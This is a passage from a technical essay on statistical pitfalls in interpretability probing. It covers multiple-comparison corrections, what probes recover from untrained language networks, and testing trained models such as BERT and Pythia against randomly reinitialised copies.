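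Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with $\alpha/m$, $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, rejecting hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Here 0.004 and 0.009 pass, but 0.014 exceeds its threshold of 0.0125. Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests. Suppose $k$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least $k$ hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/k$. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that any of the $k$ p-values is at or below $\alpha/k$ is at most $\alpha$. Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

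The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $iq/m$, where $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. It then rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. With $q = 0.05$, the fourth p-value is below its threshold (0.030 against 0.0333) and the fifth and sixth are above theirs, so four layers are significant.

The maximum-statistic permutation test needs the data as well as the p-values. A researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probes on all six layers with the same shuffled labels, and records only the highest score. After 999 shuffles, for example, the corrected p-value for a layer is the share of runs, counting the real one, in which the highest score was at least as high as that layer's real score. A false positive at any layer requires the highest score to cross the threshold, so limiting how often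 that happens controls the family-wise error rate. If scores at different layers aren't comparable, the researcher can instead record the smallest p-value in each shuffle, an option that *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes.

For the table, suppose the smallest of the six p-values is 0.015 or less in 5% of shuffles. The corrected threshold is then 0.015, and three layers pass. The threshold would be about 0.0085 if the layers were independent and 0.05 if they were identical, so 0.015 is equivalent to correcting for between three and four independent tests.

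Robbani's study shows how high the best of many scores can be by chance. Robbani compared distances between demographic groups in Mistral-7B's activations with distances between the same groups' answers to real surveys. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the 95th percentile of the best correlation among 1,024 heads was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on which kinds of groups were compared. With the real labels, the best correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and were significant for all six kinds of groups, but they were still inflated as estimates. For groups defined by race and religion, the best correlation was 0.45, but choosing the head on one part of the data and scoring it on another gave only 0.21 to 0.32.

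The maximum-statistic test can also save computation. A permutation p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of shuffles. Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 260 tests therefore takes at least 5,199 shuffles, each with 260 refitted probes. The maximum-statistic test can use 999 shuffles, because it compares its corrected p-values with 0.05.

### When the layers are similar

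Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when neighbouring layers give similar results, but they become stricter than necessary. If six layers were exact copies, one test at the 5% level would be enough, but Bonferroni would still test each layer at the 0.83% level. The maximum-statistic test adjusts to the similarity, as long as every layer gets the same shuffled labels in each run. Shuffling separately for each layer would remove the dependence between layers and make the test nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

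Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains that it also holds under a form of positive dependence, in which a small p-value for one true null hypothesis doesn't make small p-values elsewhere less likely. Tests of whether accuracy exceeds chance at neighbouring layers plausibly meet this condition, though this isn't guaranteed for every dataset. A stricter version, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, works under any dependence by dividing $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. The divisor is 2.45 for six tests, which would leave none of the six layers in the example significant, and 6.1 for 260 tests. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that researchers often use the original procedure even where its conditions fail, because the stricter one loses so much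 power.

### Which tests belong together

Controlling the false discovery rate across several properties can let through false positives in studies of untrained models, where some properties are easy to decode and others are absent. Suppose a researcher probes 13 layers for part of speech and again for a property about which the activations carry no information. The 13 part-of-speech p-values are practically zero. If the researcher applies Benjamini-Hochberg to all 26 tests, the smallest p-value for the second property only has to be below $14 \times 0.05/26 = 0.027$, which is seven times the threshold in a separate analysis. With independent layers, at least one would pass about 30% of the time. The false discovery rate over the whole set is still only 2.5%, because it measures false rejections as a share of all rejections, and 13 of those are correct. Holm's method would keep the chance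 of any false rejection at 5%, as would applying Benjamini-Hochberg to each property separately.

Correcting each set of tests separately has the opposite weakness, because each set has up to a 5% chance of producing a false positive. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) applies Holm's method across twelve layers within each comparison of language groups. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compares layers two at a time on how well they predict activity in 416 brain regions, and corrects across regions separately for each pair. A network with 12 layers has 66 pairs, so if no layers actually differed, we would still expect up to about three pairs to show at least one false difference. A sensible set of tests includes every test that could have supported the claim, so for the claim that some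 layer encodes a property, it includes the tests on all the layers.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, treated all the tests in their study as one set when correcting for multiple comparisons. They probed three language models and a simpler word-embedding model for relations between nouns, such as "bird" being a kind of "animal". They then used permutation tests to find which model did best on each relation and which relation each model represented best. They ran 120 tests in total, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 120, giving 0.000083 per test. Without this correction, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 70% if the tests had been independent and every null hypothesis true.

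Their design also shows that a small sample can make a strict correction impossible to pass. For comparisons between models, the data points were scores from ten repetitions of cross-validation. If each repetition supplies one pair of scores, there are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to swap the scores within pairs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.001. That is above the corrected level, and the million random permutations that Cao and colleagues drew could not lower it. More repetitions would allow smaller p-values but, like extra seeds, would add no new words.

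### What correction leaves in place

Every correction that starts from a list of p-values assumes the p-values are valid. If they come from a naive test, correction can make the relative error in the false positive rate worse. Suppose the standard error for each of 13 layers is too small by a factor of 1.7, as in the earlier example of 20-token sentences. Bonferroni requires $z > 2.67$, which is only 1.57 true standard errors, so each test rejects a true null 5.9% of the time instead of 0.38%. If the layers are independent, the family-wise error rate after correction is about 55%. A maximum-statistic test avoids this problem if its shuffles respect the grouping of the data, because it estimates the spread of the scores from those shuffles.

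Even a perfect correction addresses only the null hypothesis that the probe is guessing. A probe that scores 80% on 400 balanced, independent sentences is 12 standard errors above chance, with a p-value of around $10^{-33}$. That result would survive a Bonferroni correction for a trillion tests, yet a probe can achieve it on an untrained model, for example when predicting part-of-speech tags.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats its grid of random correlations as an easy case. It argues that the original salmon study exposed an oversight that multiple-comparison corrections could fix, while the difficulties of interpreting neural networks are more fundamental. In its follow-up experiment on sentiment, every layer of a trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none stood out from randomly reinitialised copies.

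The EEG study found the same limit when it chose layers properly, using validation data. In 11 of its 36 combinations, an intermediate layer still beat the output. The largest advantage was 0.202, but the randomly initialised version of that model showed nearly the same pattern across its layers. The study therefore attributed the advantage to the architecture rather than training.

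## Experiments on untrained networks: what probes recover and why

An untrained network scrambles its input the same way every time, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which scrambled patterns go with which label. Experiments since 2018 show how well this works and on which tasks it fails.

### How information survives random layers

Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.036 for BERT's 768. Even the most similar pair in a vocabulary of 50,000 random embeddings would have a cosine of only about 0.2, so a probe can tell all the tokens apart.

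Multiplying these vectors by a random matrix keeps them apart. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitably scaled random linear map of $n$ points into $k$ dimensions changes none of the squared distances between them by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{4\ln n + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

The number of dimensions needed does not depend on the original number of dimensions, and it grows only logarithmically with $n$. For 50,000 tokens, 630 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within 50% of its original value with 99% probability.

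A linear probe can also undo a random linear map. A random square matrix $R$ has an inverse with probability 1, so if a probe with weights $w$ works on an embedding $e$, a probe with weights $wR^{-1}$ gives the same output on $Re$.

Real layers contain nonlinear steps too, which could send two different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models nevertheless give different texts different activations, both at initialisation and after training. The paper also reports billions of tests on six language models, which found no two inputs with the same activations. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can use the differences.

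Random layers also add context to each token's vector. Small random weights make a transformer's attention scores similar, so attention adds roughly an average over all the tokens visible at that position. The model also adds a vector for each position in the text, and a probe can recover word order from these vectors.

Most of the early experiments used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called its state. With random weights, the state is a scrambled record of recent words in which older words gradually fade. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that reads the sentence backwards, so each word's activations reflect its neighbours on both sides.

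### The probe as a dictionary

Suppose a probe for part-of-speech tags learns only the most frequent tag of each word in its training data. If 90% of the words in the test text occurred in training, and their most frequent tag is right 90% of the time, the probe gets $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the test words right before it guesses any of the others. In general, its accuracy is

$$ca + (1-c)g$$

where $c$ is the share of test words that it saw in training, $a$ is its accuracy on those, and $g$ is its accuracy on the rest. If always guessing "noun" is right for 15% of the unseen words, the total is 82.5%. No part of this requires the network to have learned any syntax.

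Now suppose the researcher holds out word types, so that no word in the test set occurs in the training set. Then $c = 0$, and the accuracy of a probe on random embeddings falls to 15%, because the random vector of a new noun is no closer to the vectors of other nouns than to those of verbs. Trained embeddings place similar words near each other, so a probe on them can do much better on new words. Holding out the target words still leaves a shortcut if the network mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector. A probe can then learn that the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, and apply this to a word it has never seen.

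A linear probe in $d$ dimensions can memorize arbitrary binary labels for only about $2d$ random vectors, or about 1,500 words with BERT's 768 dimensions. But a small number of frequent words makes up most of any English text, so a probe can score well by memorizing labels for only those words.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared probes on a fully untrained network against this kind of dictionary. The network was a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with 500 units in each direction and random 500-dimensional embeddings. They probed it for 45 part-of-speech tags and for 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it. The labelled data came from about 50,000 sentences of the Wall Street Journal. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can memorise more than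 a linear probe.

The table gives accuracy in percent when the probe was trained on all, 10% or 1% of the training sentences. The dictionary assigns each word its most frequent tag without using a network. The last row gives the best score of any bidirectional language model trained for the study.

| Source of the prediction | Tags, all data | Tags, 10% | Tags, 1% | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 10% | Supertags, 1% |
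|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Random embeddings | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Random LSTM, layer 1 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Random LSTM, layer 2 | 90.5 | 85.0 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 71.8 | 54.4 |
| Best trained language model | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

With plenty of data, the probe on random embeddings matches the dictionary almost exactly. The first random layer then adds about 4 points for tags and 14 for supertags. Supertags depend more on the surrounding words, which that layer mixes in. (These figures come from one random network. A second one gave scores within 1.1 points of them.)

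With 1% of the data, the order reverses for tags, and every random layer makes the probe worse. More of the test words are new to the probe, and it has seen too few combinations of neighbours to learn from them, so the neighbours mostly act as noise. The best trained model loses only 2.2 points. The trained model's lead over untrained networks therefore depends heavily on the amount of labelled data. On tags, it leads by 3 points with all the data and by almost 16 with 1%.

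Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes were memorising combinations of words, so they trained other probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activations. These probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any of the trained ones. Training can make a network discard information about exact words, and some trained networks did worse than random ones even on tags. For example, the second layer of an LSTM trained on 63 million sentences to reproduce its input scored 70.2%, against 90.5% for the same layer of the random network.

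### Sentence encoders with random weights

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. Their untrained encoders had random layers but took trained word embeddings as input. One was a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with 512 hidden units, and another was a network of eight convolutional layers. To get a sentence vector from the LSTM, they took either its last state or the maximum of each unit over the sentence.

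Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, ran the same tasks on random encoders with 4,096 dimensions. The table shows results for five of the tasks, again in percent. Depending on the task, the probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, classify the sentence's top-level grammatical structure, give the tense of its main verb, detect whether two neighbouring words had changed places, or detect whether a different noun or verb had replaced the original.

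| Encoder | Word content | Structure | Tense | Swapped words | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Averaged word embeddings (Conneau and colleagues) | 91.6 | 68.1 | 89.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Untrained LSTM, last state (Conneau and colleagues) | 43.8 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 49.8 | 51.1 |
| Untrained LSTM, maximum (Conneau and colleagues) | 88.8 | 71.8 | 89.2 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
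| LSTM trained on English-French translation, maximum (Conneau and colleagues) | 58.3 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Untrained LSTM, maximum (Wieting and Kiela) | 94.1 | 76.2 | 86.6 | 55.2 | 49.7 |

For the tense task, Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main verb in the test set occurred as a main verb in training. The untrained LSTM still scored 89.2%, practically the same as the trained one and as a plain average of word embeddings. A probe can predict the tense from the other verbs in a sentence, because in 95.2% of the test sentences most of the verbs have the same tense as the main one. Even a classifier that used only word counts reached 77.7%.

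The result on the replaced-word task is harder to explain. In one example, "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", "spoonful" replaced "ploy". Conneau and colleagues chose replacements that form word pairs about as frequent as the original ones, so a dictionary should not be enough to solve the task. They were surprised that an untrained LSTM reached 73.3%, as high as the trained ones, and suggested that the architecture had a useful bias. But in a preliminary comparison with human judges, the untrained network classified 83% of the sentences as altered, and the researchers could see no clear reason for its errors.

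Wieting and Kiela got 49.7% on the same task with an untrained LSTM of the same general design. Their best trained encoder reached only 54.5%. Conneau and colleagues got 73.0% with logistic regression, which Wieting and Kiela also used, so the type of probe doesn't explain the gap.

A likely cause is a software error that Wieting and Kiela describe elsewhere in their paper. Encoders process sentences in batches, and software pads the shorter ones with zeros to the same length. If the encoder includes this padding when it takes the maximum over a sentence, zeros replace the negative values in some sentence vectors. In a set of film reviews, the error changed the vectors of 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those sentences were positive. Sentence length was only weakly related to the labels, but the order in which the software grouped the sentences was more strongly related. An untrained LSTM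 scored 84.0% on a set of product reviews with this error and 78.7% without it.

Wieting and Kiela did not test whether the error also affected the replaced-word task, but the earlier results are consistent with that. Every LSTM that used the last state, trained or not, scored between 49.6% and 55.6%, while every network that used a maximum scored above 61%. If padding is responsible, the 73.3% is not evidence about either training or architecture.

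With that error fixed, Wieting and Kiela compared random encoders with trained ones on ten practical tasks, including sentiment, question type and similarity of meaning. The best random encoder for each task came within 1.7 points, on average, of InferSent, an LSTM trained on labelled pairs of sentences. The random encoders also beat SkipThought, which took about a month to train, by an average of 0.4 points, though SkipThought used older word embeddings. The trained encoders did better by a clearer margin on probing tasks that depend on word order. For example, SkipThought detected swapped words 69.4% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the best random encoder.

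Most of the information in these random encoders came from their trained embeddings. When Wieting and Kiela randomised the embeddings as well, the best scores fell by 5.4 points on average. The loss was 8.6 points for film reviews but only 1.4 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that task, a word that is new to the probe can still help if it occurs in both sentences, because the probe can detect the match without any information about the word's meaning. Sentiment depends on that meaning, and a new word's random vector provides almost no information about it. Even so, an average of random 4,096-dimensional embeddings was enough to classify 72.1% of film reviews correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

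The distribution of the random weights also affects scores. The random LSTM averaged 81.8 across the ten tasks when its weights were small and drawn from a uniform distribution, but 69.4 when they were drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A baseline described only as "untrained" can therefore be strong or weak.

### Predicting syntax trees

A dictionary works for labels that belong to single words. It works less well for relations between words, since the same two words can have a direct grammatical link in one sentence and none in another. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used a probe that learns a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance

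$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

between the activations of words $i$ and $j$ matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. They found such a matrix for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, which included random ones. This is stronger evidence of learning than accuracy on tags. It doesn't mean that the random baselines were at chance, because many grammatical links join neighbouring words, and position alone gives a probe a good start.

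Later work found that word identity still contributed to the scores of trained models. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical sentences made of invented words. The share of grammatical links recovered by one type of probe fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With another type, BERT's advantage over a baseline shrank by 53%. Some of this drop may come from the models rather than from memorisation by the probes, because the invented words were new to the models too.

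### Random transformers that can add

Random layers can do more than preserve their input. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random layers of a two-layer transformer and trained only the embeddings and the final output matrix. With a hidden size of 1,024, the model reached perfect median accuracy over ten restarts on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, and finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input. A fully trained LSTM reached only 53.0% on the ten-digit addition task.

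This differs from probing because the trained embeddings can present the input in whatever form the random layers process usefully. Zhong and Andreas found that training moves the activations into a small subspace in which the frozen layers already perform the computation. With a hidden size of 16, the random transformer's accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained transformer of that size reached 97.2%. Memorisation doesn't explain the random transformer's success, because on a separate task that required storing arbitrary facts, it stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.9 for a fully trained one.

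They also tried training only the output matrix, which is much closer to training a linear probe on an untrained network. On modular addition, this got 47.9% of the training examples right but only 0.4% of the test examples, where chance is 0.5%. Each number in the test set had appeared in training, but the pairs were new, so memorizing the training pairs didn't help. Accuracy was 17.7% on finding the value after a marker and 27.3% on ten-digit addition. Probes on untrained networks can therefore perform very well on tasks that only require looking up the answer, but very badly when they have to compute it.

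The successful random transformers also contained structures that researchers usually attribute to training. Some attention patterns resembled those that trained models use to look up earlier tokens, and the embeddings for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained models. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, also produce plausible-looking ones on random transformers.

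### Untrained models and brain scans

Untrained language models can also predict brain activity. In these studies, volunteers read or listen to sentences in an MRI scanner, researchers run the same sentences through a model, and a linear regression predicts the scans from the model's activations. *The Hidden Knowledge of Untrained Neural Language Models*, a master's thesis by Ware (2024), describes earlier work by Schrimpf and colleagues, who found that trained models came close to the best score that the noise in the scans allows and untrained models reached about half that score.

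Giving each word its own random vector does not seem to be enough to predict the scans, since Schrimpf and colleagues found that random word embeddings as large as those of GPT-2-XL predicted them poorly. The initial weights also matter. Ware reports that Hosseini and colleagues redrew the first layer of an untrained GPT-2 from a simple normal distribution, and the model no longer predicted the scans above chance.

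Ware tested whether untrained GPT-2 models predict brain activity because their activations encode simple features of words. He ran about 8,000 words of text through trained and untrained versions and fitted linear probes for part of speech, word frequency, position in the sentence and similar features. Probes on the untrained models predicted many of these features, especially part of speech and the frequencies of words and short word sequences, though less well than probes on the trained models.

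The probes also predicted features of the next word better than features of the previous one, although GPT-2 reads from left to right and had received the previous word but not the next. This may be because random attention dilutes the previous word. Each word had hundreds of words before it, so if attention was spread fairly evenly, the previous word contributed well under 1% of the attention output. The current word remained prominent, and knowing that it is "the", for example, makes the next word much easier to predict.

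Word features explain only part of the brain result. In deeper layers of the untrained models, predictions of the scans improved while predictions of word features got worse. If word features were the whole explanation, the two should improve or worsen together. Deeper layers contain more information about the preceding text, so context or position may explain some of the rest, but Ware's experiments do not settle this.

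These studies also allow a rough comparison of architectures. A random LSTM gives the most weight to the nearest words, which fits the large gain on supertags in Zhang and Bowman's first layer. A random transformer keeps the current word and adds a diffuse average of its context. For predicting brain activity, Ware reports that Pasquiou and colleagues found BERT better than GPT-2, and untrained LSTMs better than untrained versions of either. Schrimpf and colleagues had found GPT-2 better than BERT. The two studies differed in several ways, including how they trained their models, so neither ranking is secure.

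### Which rejections are correct

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues has a direct consequence for the chance null. If different texts always produce different activations, then knowing all the activations is equivalent to knowing the text:

$$P\big(Y \mid h_\theta(X)\big) = P(Y \mid X)$$

The null hypothesis of chance performance is then false for an untrained transformer whenever the label depends on the text at all. Part of speech, tense, sentence structure, sentiment and brain responses to the sentences all depend on the text, so rejecting the null for them is correct.

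The equation holds for the activations of the whole text. Averaging over tokens can lose information. For example, averaged embeddings score near chance on swapped words. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations for one word contain nothing about later words beyond what can be inferred from the text so far.

A probe can also score at chance when the activations contain the information. In the modular addition experiment, the random activations reflected both numbers, which together determine the answer, yet the trained output matrix did no better than guessing on new pairs. A chance-level score on an untrained network therefore shows only that this probe, with this amount of data, could not extract the information.

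A test on the vectors altered by the padding error would correctly find that they predict the labels, so the result would not be a statistical false positive. However, the information would come from the order of the sentences in a file.

With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error for a two-way task is 0.5 points, so most of the scores in these studies are far too high to be luck. The exceptions are close to 50%. For example, the untrained LSTM that used its last state scored 51.1% on the replaced-word task (one-sided p = 0.014). That is significant on its own, but not after a Bonferroni correction, because Conneau and colleagues tested three untrained encoders on ten tasks each, and the threshold for 30 tests is 0.0017. With logistic regression, the same encoder scored 49.9%.

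## Testing a trained model against reinitialised copies

The reinitialisation test checks the training null by comparing the trained model with randomly initialised copies of the same network. It needs no data beyond what the original probe used.

### Running the test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the test in a general form that also covers other interpretability methods. For a probe, the steps are:

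1. Choose a statistic $T$ in advance, such as held-out accuracy at layer 6.
2. Draw $B$ new sets of random weights for the same architecture, each with its own seed.
3. Run the complete probing procedure on the trained model and on every copy, using the same texts, labels and folds.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained model, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}$$

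If 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is $4/101 = 0.040$.

The procedure for choosing the probe's settings has to be the same for every network, but the settings themselves may differ. Activations in a random network can be much larger or smaller than in a trained one, so a regularisation strength tuned on the trained model could lower the probe's performance on the copies. It is fairer to tune the probe separately on each network. If the researcher reports the trained model's result at its best layer, each copy's result should also come from its own best layer.

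The formula is one-sided, so it only detects improvements. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, an LSTM trained to reproduce its input scored 20 points below an untrained one on part-of-speech tags. This test would give the trained LSTM a p-value close to 1, although training had clearly changed it.

### Why the p-value is valid

The argument is the same as for the label permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. If the training null is true and the trained model's score is exchangeable with those of the copies, the trained model is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ scores. The p-value is at most 5% only when the trained model ranks in the top $0.05(B+1)$ places, rounded down, which therefore happens at most 5% of the time for any $B$. Copies that tie with the trained model are ranked above it, which can only lower the false positive rate.

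This guarantee requires the added 1 in the formula. With 20 copies, the test rejects only if no copy matches the trained model, which has a probability of $1/21$, or 4.8%. If the researcher divided the plain count by 20 instead, one matching copy would give $p = 0.05$, and the error rate would be $2/21$, or 9.5%.

Exchangeability is a demanding condition here because all the networks are scored on the same texts and labels. Random copies of one architecture tend to benefit from the same chance differences between the positive and negative reviews in a sample. A trained model's activations are organised differently, so it may benefit from those differences more or less than the copies do.

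Suppose the labels are assigned by coin toss, so no network has any information about them, and every network's score has the same mean and variance across datasets. For illustration, let the scores of any two reinitialised copies have a correlation of 0.8, and let the trained model's score have a correlation of 0.5 with each copy's. If the scores are normally distributed and there are many copies, the trained model will exceed their 95th percentile about 21% of the time. A low p-value can therefore reflect chance patterns in one dataset. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also reporting uncertainty over the data, for example by bootstrapping stored activations. For film reviews, this would mean resampling whole reviews and checking whether the trained model still outscores the copies.

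### How many copies to draw

The number of copies, $B$, determines the smallest possible p-value, $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. It also affects the test's power. If 1% of random initialisations can match a trained model, a test with 20 copies detects the difference at the 5% level 82% of the time, because a single matching copy makes the result non-significant. With 100 copies, the result stays significant with up to four matches, so the test detects the difference more than 99% of the time.

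One hundred copies are still too few for a Bonferroni correction over 13 layers, which requires a p-value of at most $0.05/13 = 0.00385$ and therefore at least 259 copies. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/101 = 0.0099$, so no result would be significant under Bonferroni or Holm even if the trained model beat every copy at every layer. Under the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a p-value of 0.0099 is significant if at least three layers reach it.

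Researchers can avoid the extra copies with a maximum-statistic version of the test. For each layer, they standardise the scores using the mean and standard deviation over all 101 networks. They then take each network's highest standardised score and rank the trained model's maximum among the others. This gives one p-value for all 13 layers, and 100 copies are enough for the 5% level.

### Three experiments on BERT and Pythia

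*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies and ten-fold cross-validation in each.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over a sentence and trained a linear probe to classify it as positive or negative. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable at the 5% level from the 100 randomly reinitialised copies. A layer fails this test when at least five copies match or beat it.

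BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over its reinitialised copies, measured as an effect size, rose clearly in the later layers. With more sentences, the result might have been significant, because part of the variation between copies comes from fitting probes to limited data. The safer conclusion is that a linear probe on averaged activations gets much of its accuracy from information about the words themselves, which a random network also preserves.

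For part-of-speech tags, the researchers used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of annotated news text, and trained one logistic regression probe per layer on the activations of individual tokens. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, the only layers that scored significantly above the reinitialised copies. Their effect sizes were much smaller against these copies than against a baseline that always chose the most common tag.

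It is surprising that the other layers did not stand out, because Zhang and Bowman's best trained model beat untrained networks by almost 16 points when the probe had about 500 labelled sentences, roughly the number used here. The studies used different architectures and corpora, which may explain the difference, but neither study alone can settle the question.

The third experiment concerned geography. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that linear probes can predict a place's location from a language model's activations for its name, and had suggested that such models contain a map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated one of their experiments on Pythia-160m, predicting latitude and longitude with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The random copies kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in all the layers above.

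The measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. It was already about 0.45 at the embeddings, before any layer had processed the names. Pieces of names carry geographical information. For example, a place with "San" in its name is more likely to be in California than in Norway. $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through all the random layers. It was slightly higher in the trained layers than in the random ones, and by the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the average copy.

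That figure can be large even if the trained layers added little, because it divides the trained model's lead by the spread of the copies' scores, which can be tiny when the copies all share the same embeddings. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, for example, a lead of 25 standard deviations would be only 0.05 in $R^2$. The experiment supports the claim that Pythia's layers learned something about geography, but much of what a probe can read from them was already in the embeddings.

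### What each random model holds fixed

Randomising different parts of the network tests different claims. The table compares five options that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests.

| Random model | What changes | What stays | What a higher trained score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation | All weights, including embeddings | Architecture and tokenizer | Training helped, perhaps only through the embeddings |
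| Layers only | All weights above the embeddings | Trained embeddings | The trained layers added something to the embeddings |
| One layer | The weights of a single layer | The rest of the trained model | This layer helps, or later layers depend on it |
| Random rotation | The axes of the activation space | Distances and angles | The result depends on individual coordinates |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The rest of training | Starting weights and early training | The score rose after this point |

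A fully reinitialised model keeps its tokenizer, which was learned from text. Parra (2026) makes this point about untrained transformers in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, a study of how well language models predict brain activity. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces, so even a network with entirely random weights receives some information about word frequency.

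Keeping the trained embeddings gives a stronger baseline for claims about the layers, but it makes the test useless at the embeddings themselves, where every copy has exactly the trained model's score and the p-value is therefore 1. The 0.45 for place names does not show whether training improved the embeddings, but a comparison with fully random copies would.

Randomising one layer creates a different problem, because the trained layers after it receive input unlike any they received in training. Parra's experiments show how badly mismatched parts can work together. One model trained on English stories had a brain-prediction score of 0.114 at a late layer. When Parra combined all its layers with the embeddings of models trained on computer code, three of the four combinations scored about 0.07 and the fourth −0.01. Parra notes that such a failure could mean either that the parts are incompatible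 or that the information is missing. The same two explanations apply to a low score after randomising one layer.

A random rotation has no effect at all on an ordinary linear probe. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, then $R^\top R$ is the identity, and

$$(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top R^\top R h = w^\top h$$

For any probe with weights $w$ on the original activations $h$, a probe with weights $Rw$ makes identical predictions on the rotated activations $Rh$. $w$ and $Rw$ also have the same length, so ridge regression and other probes that penalise squared weights give the same result too. Every rotated copy therefore ties with the original, so the test can never reject the null hypothesis. Rotation is only informative for methods that depend on the choice of axes, such as a probe restricted to a few individual neurons, or when the researcher rotates one layer and probes a later one.

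Partly trained checkpoints show when a score rises during training, but they can't replace the random copies in the p-value formula. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia-1.4B, which has 154 public checkpoints. These all come from one training run, so they are not independent draws, and the final model's rank among them is not a valid p-value.

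### The size of the random weights

Researchers also have to decide how large the random weights should be. Song and colleagues studied this with 156 untrained networks based on eight modern language models. They kept the trained embeddings and drew the layer weights from normal distributions with standard deviations between 0.005 and 1. They ran 96 long documents through each network and measured, at each layer, how easily one document's activations could be told apart from those of the others and in how many directions the tokens within a document varied.

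With small weights, most networks collapsed, meaning that the tokens of each document bunched together along a few directions. Documents were easy to tell apart, but words within a document were not. With large weights, most networks became noisy, with tokens varying in many directions and documents becoming hard to distinguish. Song and colleagues classified 58 networks as collapsed and 90 as noise. Only eight fell mainly in the region between, where all eight trained models were.

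The more conventional of the two schemes randomises the weight matrices but leaves the normalisation settings at their usual starting values. With this scheme, the switch from collapse to noise came at a standard deviation between 0.014 and 0.04. That range includes 0.02, the default for these architectures in the Hugging Face library. Two researchers who both use "random weights" could therefore get very different baselines because of small differences in scale or architecture.

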